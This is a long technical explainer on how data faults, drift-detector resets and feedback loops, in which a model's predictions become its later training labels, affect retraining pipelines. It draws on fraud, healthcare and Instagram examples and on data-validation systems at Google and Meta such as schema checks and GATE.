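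Resetting the drift detector doesn't necessarily help. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that alarms can persist even after a rollback, because corrupt records that are still arriving contaminate the detector again straight after the reset. Their system instead quarantines records that fail a quality check, so these records don't update the detector. Only records that pass the check can change its baseline, which prevents the baseline from moving towards the fault.

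Quarantine keeps out only the faulty records that the check detects. When Sadeghian and colleagues replaced feature values with random ones, the check caught 99.9% of the corrupt records. They also designed a subtler fault to evade the check, changing the units in some records and removing a few values. The check caught only 0.5% of these records, although the fault raised error by 4.1 percentage points.

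Quarantine can also keep useful records from the detector. When Sadeghian and colleagues switched off the check, they found no clear difference on average across four of their data streams. On a stream of about 452,000 insect-sensor records, switching it off improved the net score by the equivalent of 13,030 correct predictions. They suggest that the quarantine had delayed the detection of real drift in that stream.

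Any rule that flags unusual days also works less well when faults are common. Shankar and colleagues counted the days with a serious performance problem in two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month. The share was 17% to 33% in one dataset and 44% to 59% in the other, depending on how strictly they defined a problem. They counted sharp falls in clicks as problems, so some of the problems may not have been data faults. Still, at the second dataset's rate, a seven-day window would contain three or four bad days on average. Shankar and colleagues conclude that rules based on standard deviations are useless for pipelines with frequent corruption.

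### Which faults outlast the repair

How long a fault affects the model depends on what the next version reuses from earlier data or models. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) distinguishes retraining, which builds a model from scratch, from adaptation, which adjusts an existing one. A model built from scratch using only data from after the repair is unaffected by the fault, provided the features are correct.

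Faulty data can take a while to damage a model because labels arrive late. For example, a fraud pipeline might label undisputed payments as genuine after 30 days and train every day on the latest 15 days of labelled payments. A fault affects the payments of days 1 to 3, and engineers repair it on the evening of day 3. The faulty payments first enter the training data on day 31, and the last of them leave after day 47. The pipeline therefore trains 17 daily models on faulty payments, all of them weeks after the repair, when the live feed looks healthy. The delay also gives the team almost four weeks to remove the bad records, although payments that investigators check get their labels sooner and would bring the fault in earlier.

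Some pipelines never drop old data. In the retraining problem at Meta, as Shankar and colleagues define it, the model trains on data from every earlier day, so faulty data stays in the training set and makes up a shrinking share of it. If a quarter of payments had the error code −1 for three days, the weight in the earlier example would be 1.82 after 30 days of data and 1.98 after 300, close to the correct value of 2. With −999, it would still be almost zero after 300 days. At least in a linear model, adding more data therefore offsets mild faults but not extreme values.

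*Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* calls it naive to include all historical data with equal weight, since some of it may be harmful to learn from. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) presents a system for repairing small language models in production. In its experiments, retraining on all the data indiscriminately led to a sharp drop in performance at the first stage with noisy data. Before retraining, the system checks which earlier model and data the current model came from, then decides whether to extend the old training set or build a new one.

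Finding faulty records in a large training set can be hard. *No Second Run* (2026) is a first-hand account of two pilot runs of language-model training, without automatic retraining. AI agents noticed repetitive patterns in the trained model's answers to greetings and common questions. People chose which suspicious data to investigate first, and the agents traced it through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. In one case, files with sensitive information and repetitive configuration text had entered the training data and later appeared in the model's output. The team changed the stages responsible and retested the model.

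A fault can also persist in stored features. Suppose a fraud model uses each cardholder's average spending over the last 30 payments, and a fault records one €40 payment in cents, as 4,000. If the other payments were also €40, the average becomes €172. It stays too high until the bad entry drops out 30 payments later, even if engineers repair the feed within the hour. They would also need to recalculate the stored average and correct any training records that contain it. Similarly, repairing the failed call at Google would not by itself have changed the −1s already in the training data.

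With incremental updates, which adjust the existing model as new data arrive, the effect of a fault fades gradually. Suppose each day's update moves a weight a tenth of the way towards the value that the day's data support. The weight starts at its correct value of 2, and the faulty data support a value of 1. After seven days of faulty data, the weight is 1.48. It then takes 23 days of clean data to return to within 0.05 of the correct value. Smaller updates would limit the initial damage but slow the recovery.

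People can also contaminate training data deliberately. The model learns from these records just as it learns from accidental errors, but they may be harder to spot than an error code, and repairing a feed won't stop them. Restricting who can add data makes contamination harder, and recording where each example came from makes it easier to undo.

A fault can also survive through a warm start, in which training begins from the previous model's weights. A neural network, or any model whose training stops early, can retain some of what the previous model learned from the faulty data. The starting point doesn't matter for a simple linear model that trains until it reaches the single best solution.

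*SCOUT* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language-model training, where hardware faults can silently corrupt a model's numbers. The corruption may reach several recent checkpoints (saved states of the training run) before anyone detects it. Restarting from the newest checkpoint can then bring the error back, so SCOUT resumes only from checkpoints that have passed its checks.

In a pipeline that retrains often, rolling back one version may not remove the effects of faulty data. If eight models in a row learned from data recorded during a two-day fault, going back one version from the eighth restores another faulty model. The team needs the last version that learned only from data recorded before the fault. To find it, they have to know which records each version used and when the fault began, which may be well before the first alarm.

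## How a model's own outputs corrupt its next training labels

Going back to a clean model doesn't remove the labels that people recorded while acting on a faulty model's scores. Some of those labels depended on the scores, and the next model will learn from them. This cycle, in which a model's outputs affect the data that later versions learn from, is called a feedback loop. A loop can also start without any fault in the input features, because every model makes some mistakes.

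### Three routes from a prediction to a label

A model corrupts its next training labels most directly when people adopt its answers as the labels. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments, and investigators are so busy that they accept every alert. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the new training data will contain about five false fraud labels for every real fraud. In the card-fraud system described earlier, investigators phone the cardholder, so their labels rest on evidence from outside the model. Other sources of labels have no such check. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention in *Data Feedback Loops* that Google researchers started watermarking a translation model's output because they worried that it was training on its own translations from the web.

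A prediction can also prompt an intervention that changes the outcome. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. Doctors who believe it may give painkillers instead of treatment, and the patient then dies. The death makes the prediction look correct, so the next model is more likely to repeat the mistake. An intervention can also make a correct warning look wrong. If a model flags an account that thieves are about to empty and the bank adds a security check, the theft fails and the account is recorded as having no fraud.

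Much of the evidence on such loops comes from simulations, but *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of a real system. Malik (2020) found that Zillow's house-price estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

With selective labelling, the labels are correct, but only the cases that the model approves receive one. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose it refuses any group with an estimated default rate above 10%, and a few unlucky early loans have given one group an estimate of 12% when its true rate is 6%. The lender stops lending to this group, so no new repayments arrive to correct the estimate. Overestimates of risk therefore last much longer than underestimates, which lead the lender to make more loans and discover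 the error.

Selective labelling can happen without machine learning. Doctors learn what a disease looks like from diagnosed cases, and *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how this can reinforce errors if some patients are less likely to be diagnosed correctly. According to Adam and colleagues, Ensign and colleagues (2018) proved that a city that allocates police only in proportion to the crime they discover will eventually send them all to the area that had slightly more crime to begin with.

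### How copied labels add up

A simple calculation shows how far adopted labels can push a model. Let c be the share of wrong labels in the latest training data, and suppose the model's error rate is

e = e₀ + a·c

where e₀ is the error rate with perfect labels and a measures how strongly wrong labels raise it. People copy a share f of the next labels from the model, and the other labels are correct. A copied label is wrong whenever the model is wrong, so the next share of wrong labels is

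c_next = f·e

Together, these give e_next = e₀ + a·f·e. Each round of retraining multiplies any extra error by a·f. If a·f is below 1, the error rate settles at e₀/(1 − a·f). With e₀ = 0.05 and a = 1, it settles at 0.10 if people copy half the labels (f = 0.5) and at 0.50 if they copy nine-tenths (f = 0.9).

The table shows both cases, starting with the first model, which was trained on perfect labels. It also shows how much of the added error remains after a fault in a single round raises the error rate by 10 percentage points.

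| Rounds of retraining | Error rate, f = 0.5 | Error rate, f = 0.9 | Left of the fault, f = 0.5 | Left of the fault, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 7.5% | 9.5% | 5.0 points | 9.0 points |
| 5 | 9.8% | 23.4% | 0.3 points | 5.9 points |
| 10 | 10.0% | 34.3% | under 0.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 10.0% | 44.5% | under 0.1 points | 1.2 points |

With f = 0.5, the effect of the fault falls below one point after four rounds. With f = 0.9, that takes 22 rounds, or almost two years for a pipeline that retrains monthly, even if engineers repair the fault on the first day.

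If a·f is 1 or more, the error rate keeps rising until it reaches some ceiling. This can happen when a model exaggerates the patterns in its training data, which puts a above 1. But a may be well below 1 when random labelling errors partly cancel out. Copied errors are less likely to cancel out, since a model tends to make the same mistake on similar cases. The calculation assumes that each model trains only on the newest labels. A pipeline that keeps its older, correct labels would get worse more slowly.

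### When a warning prevents the outcome

These equations don't cover interventions that prevent the outcome, which Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. In what they call naive updating, a team fits a new risk score to recent outcomes and ignores the old score's effect on them. The old score prompted interventions, so the outcomes show the risk that remained after people had acted. If the new score replaces the old one, it is miscalibrated because its estimates include the protective effect of those interventions.

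Write ρ for the current score and h(ρ) for the risk that remains once people have responded to it. Naive updating gives

ρ_next = h(ρ)

If higher scores prompt more protection, h falls as ρ rises. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updates then lead either to a single value or to endless alternation between two values. Applying a falling function twice gives a rising one, so every second score moves steadily in one direction. Since a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, that sequence must approach a limit. The odd-numbered and even-numbered versions may or may not share a limit.

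Suppose thieves would defraud 40 of every 1,000 accounts of a certain type, but only 10 if the bank adds a security check. The bank adds the check wherever the predicted rate is at least 20 per 1,000. The first model predicts 40, so the bank adds the check and observes 10. The second model, trained on that result, predicts 10, so the bank removes the check and fraud returns to 40. Each model fits its training data but predicts the wrong rate for the period when it is used. A drift detector would probably raise an alarm at every swing, and each retraining would cause the next one.

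The predictions can settle if the bank responds gradually. If it adjusts its protection so that the remaining fraud rate is 40 − 0.5ρ, where ρ is the predicted rate, successive models predict 40, 20, 30, 25 and so on, approaching 26.7. At that rate, the predictions match the observed fraud exactly. But a manager who took 26.7 as the fraud rate without protection would underestimate the true rate of 40 by a third.

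The equation assumes that people respond to a given score the same way each time and that the underlying risk is stable. Real teams change their procedures, so exact alternation is probably rare. More generally, a score that fits recent outcomes well can still be a poor guide to action, even without any retraining. One expert wrote, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that a new study had proved that relying on accurate prediction alone can sometimes lead to worse outcomes for patients.

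### Simulated loops in intensive care

Adam and colleagues tested the loop in 2020 on records from 31,269 patients who had spent at least 48 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of them died. The models predicted death, and whenever one wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation changed that patient's label to death in the next model's training data. After each update, the researchers reset the decision threshold to target a 20% false positive rate, meaning that 20% of survivors would be wrongly predicted to die.

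With correct labels, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did much better with yearly updates than without them. With the altered labels, a never-updated model from 1997 did better than the updated one.

The damage to logistic regression, a simpler model, was less visible because its AUC stayed stable while its false positive rate kept climbing over 50 updates. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The updates roughly preserved this order but moved the boundary, so the model wrongly predicted death for more survivors. Resetting the threshold didn't prevent this because the data used to reset it included the altered labels.

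The update method also mattered, and one that handles drift well can make a feedback loop worse. The false positive rate rose least when the models used all the data collected so far, including the original training set. Refitting on only the past year was among the worst methods, although earlier research on data from the same hospital had recommended it because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

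In another set of simulations, clinicians followed the model only some of the time, which slowed the rise in false positives. The researchers also tried lowering clinicians' trust as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. Trust depended on the false positive rate in the original training data, which fell for the random forest as the threshold moved. The simulated clinicians therefore trusted the random forest more while it was getting worse on new patients.

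Adam and colleagues call their work a worst-case analysis. It involved no real doctors, and the main tests recorded every false prediction of death as an actual death, a far higher rate than anyone would expect in a hospital. On simple artificial data, the models first got worse and then recovered as correct labels accumulated.

In 2022, Adam and colleagues extended the tests to income and credit risk data and to neural networks of different sizes. In most tests, they again assumed that every false positive became a label. With an initial false positive rate of 20% on the hospital data, larger networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Without the loop, the largest network performed better than logistic regression once it had enough data.

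How often models were updated made no significant difference when they kept all their earlier data. When they used a sliding window that dropped older records, frequent updates did more damage than infrequent ones. A pipeline that retrains on recent data after every drift alarm resembles the frequently updated sliding-window models, at least if its alarms are frequent.

In one comparison, simulated corrections removed a random half of the errors that a model with a 20% false positive rate would have added to the labels. That model deteriorated considerably less than an uncorrected model with a 10% rate, even though about the same number of wrong labels entered at the first update in both cases. Random correction removed some mistakes of every kind, while the stricter model avoided only the borderline ones. Correcting labels afterwards can therefore be more effective than making the model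 more cautious, although the simulated corrections were always right and a real reviewer's would not be.

### When the loop stays within bounds

If every mistake becomes a label, little stops the feedback loop. Taori and Hashimoto study a milder case, in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model to the training set. They track a bias statistic, such as the share of pictures that the model labels as dogs.

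Their stability condition is that a newly trained model's bias must differ from that of its training data by no more than a small amount, δ. They call this consistent calibration. If it holds for every set of labels that could arise, and if δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total amplification is at most

δ·(m + k)/m

however many rounds follow. Since f = k/(m + k), this equals δ/(1 − f), which has the same form as the earlier result with a = 1. If the model provides half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ. If it provides 80%, the limit is 5δ.

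Whether δ is small depends partly on how the model turns probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of female health workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the most likely answer labels them all as nurses, so the next training set contains too many nurses. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time preserves the original proportions, though it mislabels more pictures.

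Their experiments fit this account fairly well. In an image dataset that was half dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model made 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it made 50%. A loop can make a model more accurate as well as more biased. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset grew to ten times its original size.

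The results were much worse on a task that included labelling the sex of people in pictures. In the chosen categories, about 70% of the people were female, but the first model predicted 90%. This makes δ about 20 points, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection. After 16 rounds, the models predicted female in 97% of cases when 80% of the new labels were model-made, and in 95% of cases even when people made half of the new labels.

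In a text-writing test, a language model that searched for the most likely continuation went from 2.5 quotation marks per text to 5.7 in 13 rounds, exceeding the estimated limit. A model that sampled its words at random rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Deliberately overtraining the first model lowered its final figure to 0.8 but made it much worse at predicting new text.

The bound also assumes that the input distribution stays the same and that human labels continue to follow the original pattern. These conditions exclude drift, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for a fraud model whose environment is changing.

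Some developers use a model's own predictions as labels on purpose. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Doak, Smith and Ingram, 2020) describes a system that retrains on selected predictions and tries to correct their errors. Self-updating models generally did better on new data than models without updates, so the pessimistic results above don't hold in every case. But the system chose its predictions carefully, unlike people who copy a model's answers under time pressure, and it was designed for models that started with little training data.

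### Why a drift reviewer may miss the loop

In the calculation with f = 0.9, the true error rate rises from 5% to 50%. A team that measures errors against its newest labels would get a much lower rate, (1 − f)·e, because nine-tenths of those labels are copies of the model's answers and always agree with it. This measured rate drops from 5% to 0.5% when copying begins, which looks like a large improvement. It then climbs slowly as the model gets worse and settles at 5%. A reviewer who compared this final figure with the one from before the copying would see no change, although the model is now wrong half the time.

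The measured error rate also rises gradually, by less than half a percentage point per round, so a detector that compares each round with the one before may not raise an alarm. A method such as DDM, which stores the lowest past error rate, is more likely to detect the rise, unless the team resets it after every retraining. Detectors that monitor only inputs would miss it, because copying changes the labels but not the features.

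In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) reach a similar conclusion in more general terms. They treat each cycle of training and use as a transformation of the data distribution, and study the differences between predictions and recorded outcomes. Under certain conditions, these differences all shrink towards zero as the data come to follow the predictions. Under others, they spread out without limit, and only then would the model look like it was failing. The supporting experiments used two artificial datasets, so they don't show how common either case is in practice.

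A silent trial, in which a team runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, can't reveal the loop either. Adam and colleagues point out that hidden predictions don't influence the labels.

An improvement that seems too good may be a warning sign. Adam and colleagues propose comparing the share of recorded positive cases that the model had predicted before and after its release. If people are adopting the model's mistakes, this share jumps. In their simulation, with 1,000 training examples, the test detected the loop after 20 new cases when the model's false positive rate was 20%, and after 440 when it was 5%. With only 100 training examples, the false positive rate had already risen from 20% to 46% by the time the test detected the loop. They had shuffled the records to remove any trend over time, but in a live system a real change in the mix of cases could cause the same jump.

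Once wrong labels are in the data, they are hard to find. Adam and colleagues tried three methods that rank suspicious records. On the income data, all three beat chance at finding randomly placed errors, but errors from the loop were harder to identify. On the credit data, none beat chance at finding errors from the loop.

### Getting clean labels and what they cost

Liley and colleagues discuss a hold-out set, a group of people for whom nobody uses the score, so that their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence. This has an ethical drawback as well as a financial cost, because these people lose any benefit the score would have brought. Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments a day and leaves a random 1% unscored. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the unscored payments would include about two frauds a day. The bank would need 500 days to collect 1,000 frauds this way, so the hold-out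 set would be more useful for checking a model than for training one.

The equivalent for selective labelling is to approve some cases that the model would refuse. If the lender from the earlier example made 200 loans of €5,000 to the rejected group and lost the full amount on each default, the test would cost €120,000 at a default rate of 12% and €60,000 at the true rate of 6%. Random decisions may be unacceptable in medicine, where Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would stop trusting a system that treated two similar patients differently.

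Another option is to collect labels that are independent of the model. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion before the prediction appears and again immediately after. The difference shows how far the model influenced the clinician, and the team can leave unreliable cases out of the training data. Asking only afterwards doesn't work, since the prediction may already have affected the answer. Because the procedure takes clinicians' time, it's feasible only for a small random sample of patients. It also can't show whether a patient who received palliative care would have survived with treatment.

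Even a few independent labels can help a lot when most labels are copies. In the earlier calculation, reducing the copied share from 90% to 80% cuts the long-run error rate from 50% to 25%, but reducing it from 50% to 40% cuts the rate only from 10% to 8.3%.

A team can also record which labels the model may have influenced. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford's hospitals that stores each prediction with its time and input features and later pairs it with the outcome. To trace the model's influence, the record would also need to show whether anyone saw the prediction and whether they followed it. Busy staff would have to enter this extra information, and their answers may be unreliable.

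With such records, the team can leave suspect labels out of training. In the 2020 simulations by Adam and colleagues, the best practical method was to drop every new record that the model had predicted as positive. It did almost as well as removing only the incorrect labels. But dropping these records improved AUC on this dataset even without a feedback loop, so the method may work less well elsewhere. A fraud team that used it would discard every new fraud case its model had caught, leaving only the missed cases as new examples of fraud for training.

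Changes to training are easier to make, but they only slow the feedback loop. Keeping old data dilutes the wrong labels, but it also makes the model slower to learn a regime change. A threshold with fewer false positives produces fewer wrong labels, but the model misses more real cases. In 2022 tests by Adam and colleagues, giving less weight to suspicious records worked well during a feedback loop but did worse than ordinary training when there was no loop, because it slowed learning from new data.

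## Automatic data checks that run before a person is called

Automatic checks can spot many faults without any outcome data, such as a missing column, an error code or a misspelt country. They won't find labels copied from a model, because those labels look normal in every field.

Running these checks before any drift analysis leaves reviewers more time for alarms that software can't explain. If a payment's record shows that the card has made −1 payments in the past hour, the value is impossible. It points to a fault in the feed rather than a change in customers' habits, and engineers should repair the feed. A drift detector would report only that the distribution had moved, and a reviewer would then have to trace the cause by hand. Data checks can also run before labels arrive.

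### Comparing each batch with a schema

Google's system checks data against a schema, a description of what each field should contain. Zinkevich and colleagues report that by 2019, hundreds of product teams were using the system to check several petabytes of data a day.

For each field, the schema can specify the type (such as whole number or text), the minimum share of records that must include it, the number of values per record and the allowed values. Engineers can also mark a field as experimental or retired, since a fault there matters less than in a field that a live model uses.

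The software infers the schema from a training set. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as checks on types and missing values, plus loose bounds, such as that an age can't be negative. An engineer should still review the schema. If the training data contained some values of −1, the software may treat them as normal. If the data came only from the spring, the software may reject a product category that appears every December.

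When a new batch arrives, the software computes summary statistics for each field and compares them with the schema. TensorFlow's reference list of anomalies for the open-source version of the system gives the exact conditions. For example, if the schema defines a field as true or false and the data hold whole numbers, a maximum above 1 is an anomaly.

Here is how such a check might work on a batch of card payments:

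| Field | Schema | New batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in the past hour | Whole number, at least 1 | Minimum is −1 | Anomaly: repair the lookup |
| Shop's country | Code from a fixed list | Contains "de" as well as "DE" | Anomaly: correct the spelling |
| Type of shop | Code from a fixed list | Contains a new code for scooter hire | Anomaly: add the code to the schema |
| Foreign payment | 0 or 1 | Only 0s and 1s, but many domestic shops have a 1 | No anomaly |

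For each anomaly, an engineer either fixes the data or, if the data are right, changes the schema so that similar batches pass in future. If someone allows −1 just to stop an alert, the check will not flag that value during the next outage.

One Google team used the system on a model for collecting customer feedback in apps. The check found a text field whose values in the live data had never appeared in training. An engineer looked at the field and saw that the values differed only in case. The live data used lower case and the training data used mixed case, because separate code produced each. The team converted the training values to lower case, and the model measurably improved.

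The schema can also limit how much a field's distribution changes between consecutive batches or differs between training and live data. These limits are less reliable than the simple rules. Shankar and colleagues report that alerts on large differences between distributions gave too many false alarms, both in Google's work and in their own.

Colyer notes that Google has open-sourced the library at the core of its system. Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues described this version in *TensorFlow Data Validation* (2020).

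### Why Meta needed more than a schema

Meta already had schema checks, but faulty data still got through. Some of its datasets have tens of thousands of features, and the engineers who run a model often didn't create its features. They couldn't write a sensible rule for each one or keep the rules up to date as the data changed and colleagues left.

Engineers also tried alerts on completeness, the share of records in which a feature has a value. If a feature's completeness dropped by more than 30%, the engineer on call was notified. So many of the alerts were false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some improved the alerts by adjusting the threshold, but this took a lot of work, and eventually they gave up on the method.

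The number of features alone makes this outcome likely. If each of 20,000 features had a harmless drop of this size only once in ten years, the rule would still produce more than five alerts a day. It would also miss an error code such as −1, because −1 counts as a value.

With so many features, something is almost always broken, so a useful check must test whether the faults are serious enough to matter. Shankar and colleagues define a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on them performs worse the next day by more than a set amount. An unimportant feature can therefore be blank without the data counting as corrupted.

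In an approach called partition summarisation, the system divides the data into partitions, in this case one per day, and stores a few statistics for each feature in each partition. Later comparisons then don't need the petabytes of raw data. The system can compare a new day with individual earlier days, not just with the day before or an average of the whole past, so a Saturday can pass because it resembles other Saturdays.

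Shankar and colleagues first adapted existing tests to these summaries, but got too many false alarms. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which takes only the largest difference between two distributions, did worse than the Wasserstein distance, which adds up the differences. They explain that outliers in 1% of records could make the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic large. That can't be true of the standard statistic, because changing 1% of records moves the cumulative curve by at most 0.01. It could be true of their version if, as their formulas suggest, it compares the feature's values at 99 percentiles.

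### How GATE scores a day of data

GATE, the method they developed next, begins by sorting features into groups that tend to change together. It uses about a month of daily summaries, with six statistics for each feature:

- completeness
- mean
- standard deviation
- number of distinct values
- share of records with the most common value
- Wasserstein distance from the previous day's distribution

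GATE computes the covariance between every pair of features for each of six statistics, then adds up the absolute values of a pair's six covariances to measure how strongly the two features are linked. Spectral clustering, a method for dividing a network into closely linked parts, then puts each feature in exactly one group. To choose the number of groups, GATE counts the principal components (independent patterns of variation) needed to explain 95% of the variance in each statistic and uses the largest of the six counts.

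GATE then turns each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between today's value and the average of the past seven days. It ignores the sign and averages the scores within each group. With 200 groups, a day of data becomes a list of 1,200 numbers.

Averaging prevents one odd feature from setting off an alarm. Suppose a group has ten features, each with a typical score of 0.8. If one of them jumps to 5, the group's average rises only to 1.2, but if a broken feed pushes all ten to 5, the average is 5. However, averaging also dilutes a real fault in one feature. This could matter quite often, since Shankar and colleagues write that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature.

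Finally, GATE measures the distance between today's list and the lists from earlier days, leaving out days already known to be bad. It averages the distances to a fixed fraction of the closest days and raises an alert if the average is above a threshold.

A simplified case has one statistic for each of two feature groups, location and amount. Two past weekdays scored (0.7, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.8). A past Saturday and Sunday scored (2.0, 0.7) and (2.1, 0.8), with higher location scores because people travel more at weekends. A new Saturday scores (2.0, 0.9). If GATE adds up the differences in each group and averages the totals for the two closest past days, the distance is 0.2, so the day looks normal. A broken location feed that gives (5.0, 0.8) has a distance of 3.0 and probably causes an alert.

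After an alert, engineers can use GATE to list the groups with the highest scores and then the most unusual features in each. GATE exposed the Instagram audio bug described earlier. It can also show which earlier bad days the current day most resembles. For example, Thanksgiving might resemble Christmas, which would suggest that the holiday caused the alert rather than a fault.

During the first week of a deployment, GATE's alerts seemed almost random because it had too few days to compare. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule, such as a 30% drop in completeness, may be more useful until GATE has more history.

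### What the Instagram case study measured

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on the same two Instagram datasets in which they had counted the bad days. Both datasets came from the summer of 2022, and each had at least 20,000 features. The models predicted whether a user would click on recommended media.

The researchers counted a day as bad if the model's prediction loss rose, its probabilities were poorly calibrated, or clicks fell sharply. They set three levels of severity, and an engineer confirmed that the marked days had real problems that needed fixing. They then found the alert threshold at which each method caught 90% of the bad days and measured its precision there, meaning the share of alerts that fell on bad days.

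The baseline was a method by Redyuk and colleagues (2021), which also compares daily summaries with their nearest neighbours, but treats every feature separately and doesn't adjust for recent history. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times the baseline's in the first dataset and 1.3 times in the second, which average to the headline figure of 2.1. In the second dataset, however, GATE's average precision, a measure that covers all thresholds, was about 90% of the baseline's. A test based on the Wasserstein distance alone matched GATE's precision at one severity level in each dataset, but took far longer to run.

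These ratios come from very few bad days. At the highest severity level, 17% of days in the first dataset were bad, which is five or six days in a month. To catch 90% of five bad days, a method has to catch all five, so one difficult day can decide its score. Catching all five with five false alarms would give a precision of 50%, and with ten false alarms it would be 33%.

The second dataset left less room for improvement. So many of its days were bad that alerting every day would have had a precision of 44% to 59%. A perfect method could improve on that by a factor of 2.3 at most.

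The comparison also depends on hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which threshold will catch 90% of future bad days. The researchers checked alerts against recorded performance problems, but didn't compare models trained with and without GATE. The study therefore supports GATE as a better alarm, but doesn't show how much better the models would have been if GATE had blocked retraining.

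Shankar and colleagues also compare GATE with four earlier methods on whether they work without tuning, handle correlated features, track several statistics, and achieve high precision and recall. GATE meets all four criteria, and none of the others meets more than two. The criteria reflect the needs of one company with very large datasets. Shankar and colleagues say a simple completeness rule might be preferable for a pipeline with only a few features.

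### Blocking too much or too little

Blocking all retraining would avoid every broken model but quickly leave a stale one in service, while blocking too rarely releases models that have learned from faulty data. Shankar and colleagues treat this tradeoff as the central problem of data validation, which is why they care so much about precision.

A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. Let p be the probability that today's data are bad enough to damage the model, B the loss from releasing a damaged model, and S the loss from keeping the old model for one more round. Blocking is better when p·B > (1 − p)·S, or

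p > S / (S + B)

If a damaged model is nine times as harmful as a missed update, the team should block whenever p is above 10%. If it is three times as harmful, the limit is 25%. An alarm with 15% precision, as in the earlier example of a detector with a modest false-alarm rate, would justify a block in the first case but not the second.

The loss S tends to grow each time a new model is blocked, because the old model gets further out of date. This is a serious problem for pipelines with frequent faults. In the second Instagram dataset, 47% of days were bad at the middle severity level. A system that caught 90% of them with 60% precision would raise an alert on about 70% of all days, so the team could release a new model on only three days in ten.

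In the preprint, Shankar and colleagues wrote that the system should alert engineers so that they can block a model if necessary. In the conference version, the pipeline promotes a new model only if it is accurate enough on held-out data and GATE finds no problem with the data. A false alarm then delays the model even if nobody has reviewed the alarm. Neither version tries to repair bad records.

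### A filter for a continuous stream

Google's and Meta's systems check data in batches. In November 2026, Sadeghian and colleagues published a newer design, a corruption filter that checks a continuous stream and quarantines records that fail its quality check. The model still has to make a prediction for each quarantined record.

The filter estimates each feature's baseline from an initial stretch of clean data. It then flags recent records if a feature's mean or variance is more than three standard deviations from that baseline, if too many values are missing, or if a feature's value has stopped changing.

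The rule for frozen features caused false alarms at first because some features legitimately stay constant for long periods. The researchers set a separate limit for each feature, based on its longest constant run in the clean data. They also exempted features with only a few possible values from the checks on freezing and variance.

A fifth check measures the average size of the step from one record to the next. Suppose payments arrive evenly through the day and a fault replaces the hour of each payment with a random one. The mean and variance of the recorded times over a day barely change. But the times of consecutive payments, which used to be seconds apart, now differ by eight hours on average, so the check would catch the fault immediately. It would be much less useful for payment amounts, because consecutive payments usually come from unrelated customers and their amounts already vary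 at random.

If a real and lasting shift moves a feature by more than three standard deviations, the filter may keep rejecting healthy data until someone resets it. This is because the new records fail the check, and only clean records can change the baseline.

In the earlier test where the filter caught 99.9% of the corrupt records, it flagged no clean ones. On a stream with a temporary fault, it caught 95.8% of the corrupt records, and 93.5% of the records it flagged were corrupt. It caught only 0.5% of the records corrupted by the subtler fault.

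None of these figures measures how well the filter would handle ordinary faults, because the researchers had decided in advance to redesign any blatant fault that the filter caught less than half of and any subtle fault that it caught more than a tenth of. The 0.5% still shows that a harmful fault can pass every check. The drift detector ADWIN responded to the subtle fault only after about 4,200 more records. A later section covers the study's test of whether a trial release would stop models that had learned from such records.

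Removing the filter gained 13,030 correct predictions, about 3% of that insect-sensor stream. The researchers hadn't added any faults to the stream, so the filter was probably setting aside genuine changes. Removing the filter made no difference on another insect stream because it had never flagged anything there. The researchers defend the filter mainly on the grounds that it prevents corrupt records from disrupting the detector.

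### Valid values with the wrong meaning

All three systems compare values with a rule or with past data, so they have trouble with values that look ordinary but whose meaning has changed. Suppose the daily average payment is normally €40, with a standard deviation of about €1, and a payment processor starts reporting amounts in dollars, at 1.10 dollars to the euro. If the processor handles every payment, the recorded average rises to 44, four standard deviations above normal. A daily summary would show the jump, but a real 10% rise in spending would look the same. If the processor handles only a tenth of payments, the average rises to 40.4, well within the usual variation.

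A changed definition can be just as hard to detect. A bank might mark a payment as foreign whenever the shop is abroad, then switch to doing so only when the currency differs from the cardholder's own. For a German cardholder, a purchase in France would change from foreign to domestic. The field would still contain only 0s and 1s, so it would pass a schema check. A summary would show fewer foreign payments, but it would also show this if people had travelled less.

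Checks on individual fields can't detect some faults. If software attaches the right amounts to the wrong cards, every amount is still valid, and the day's mean, variance and number of distinct values don't change. GATE wouldn't detect this fault either, because it groups features but computes each statistic from one feature at a time. The first sign might be a rise in the model's errors once the labels arrive, which a reviewer could easily mistake for concept drift.

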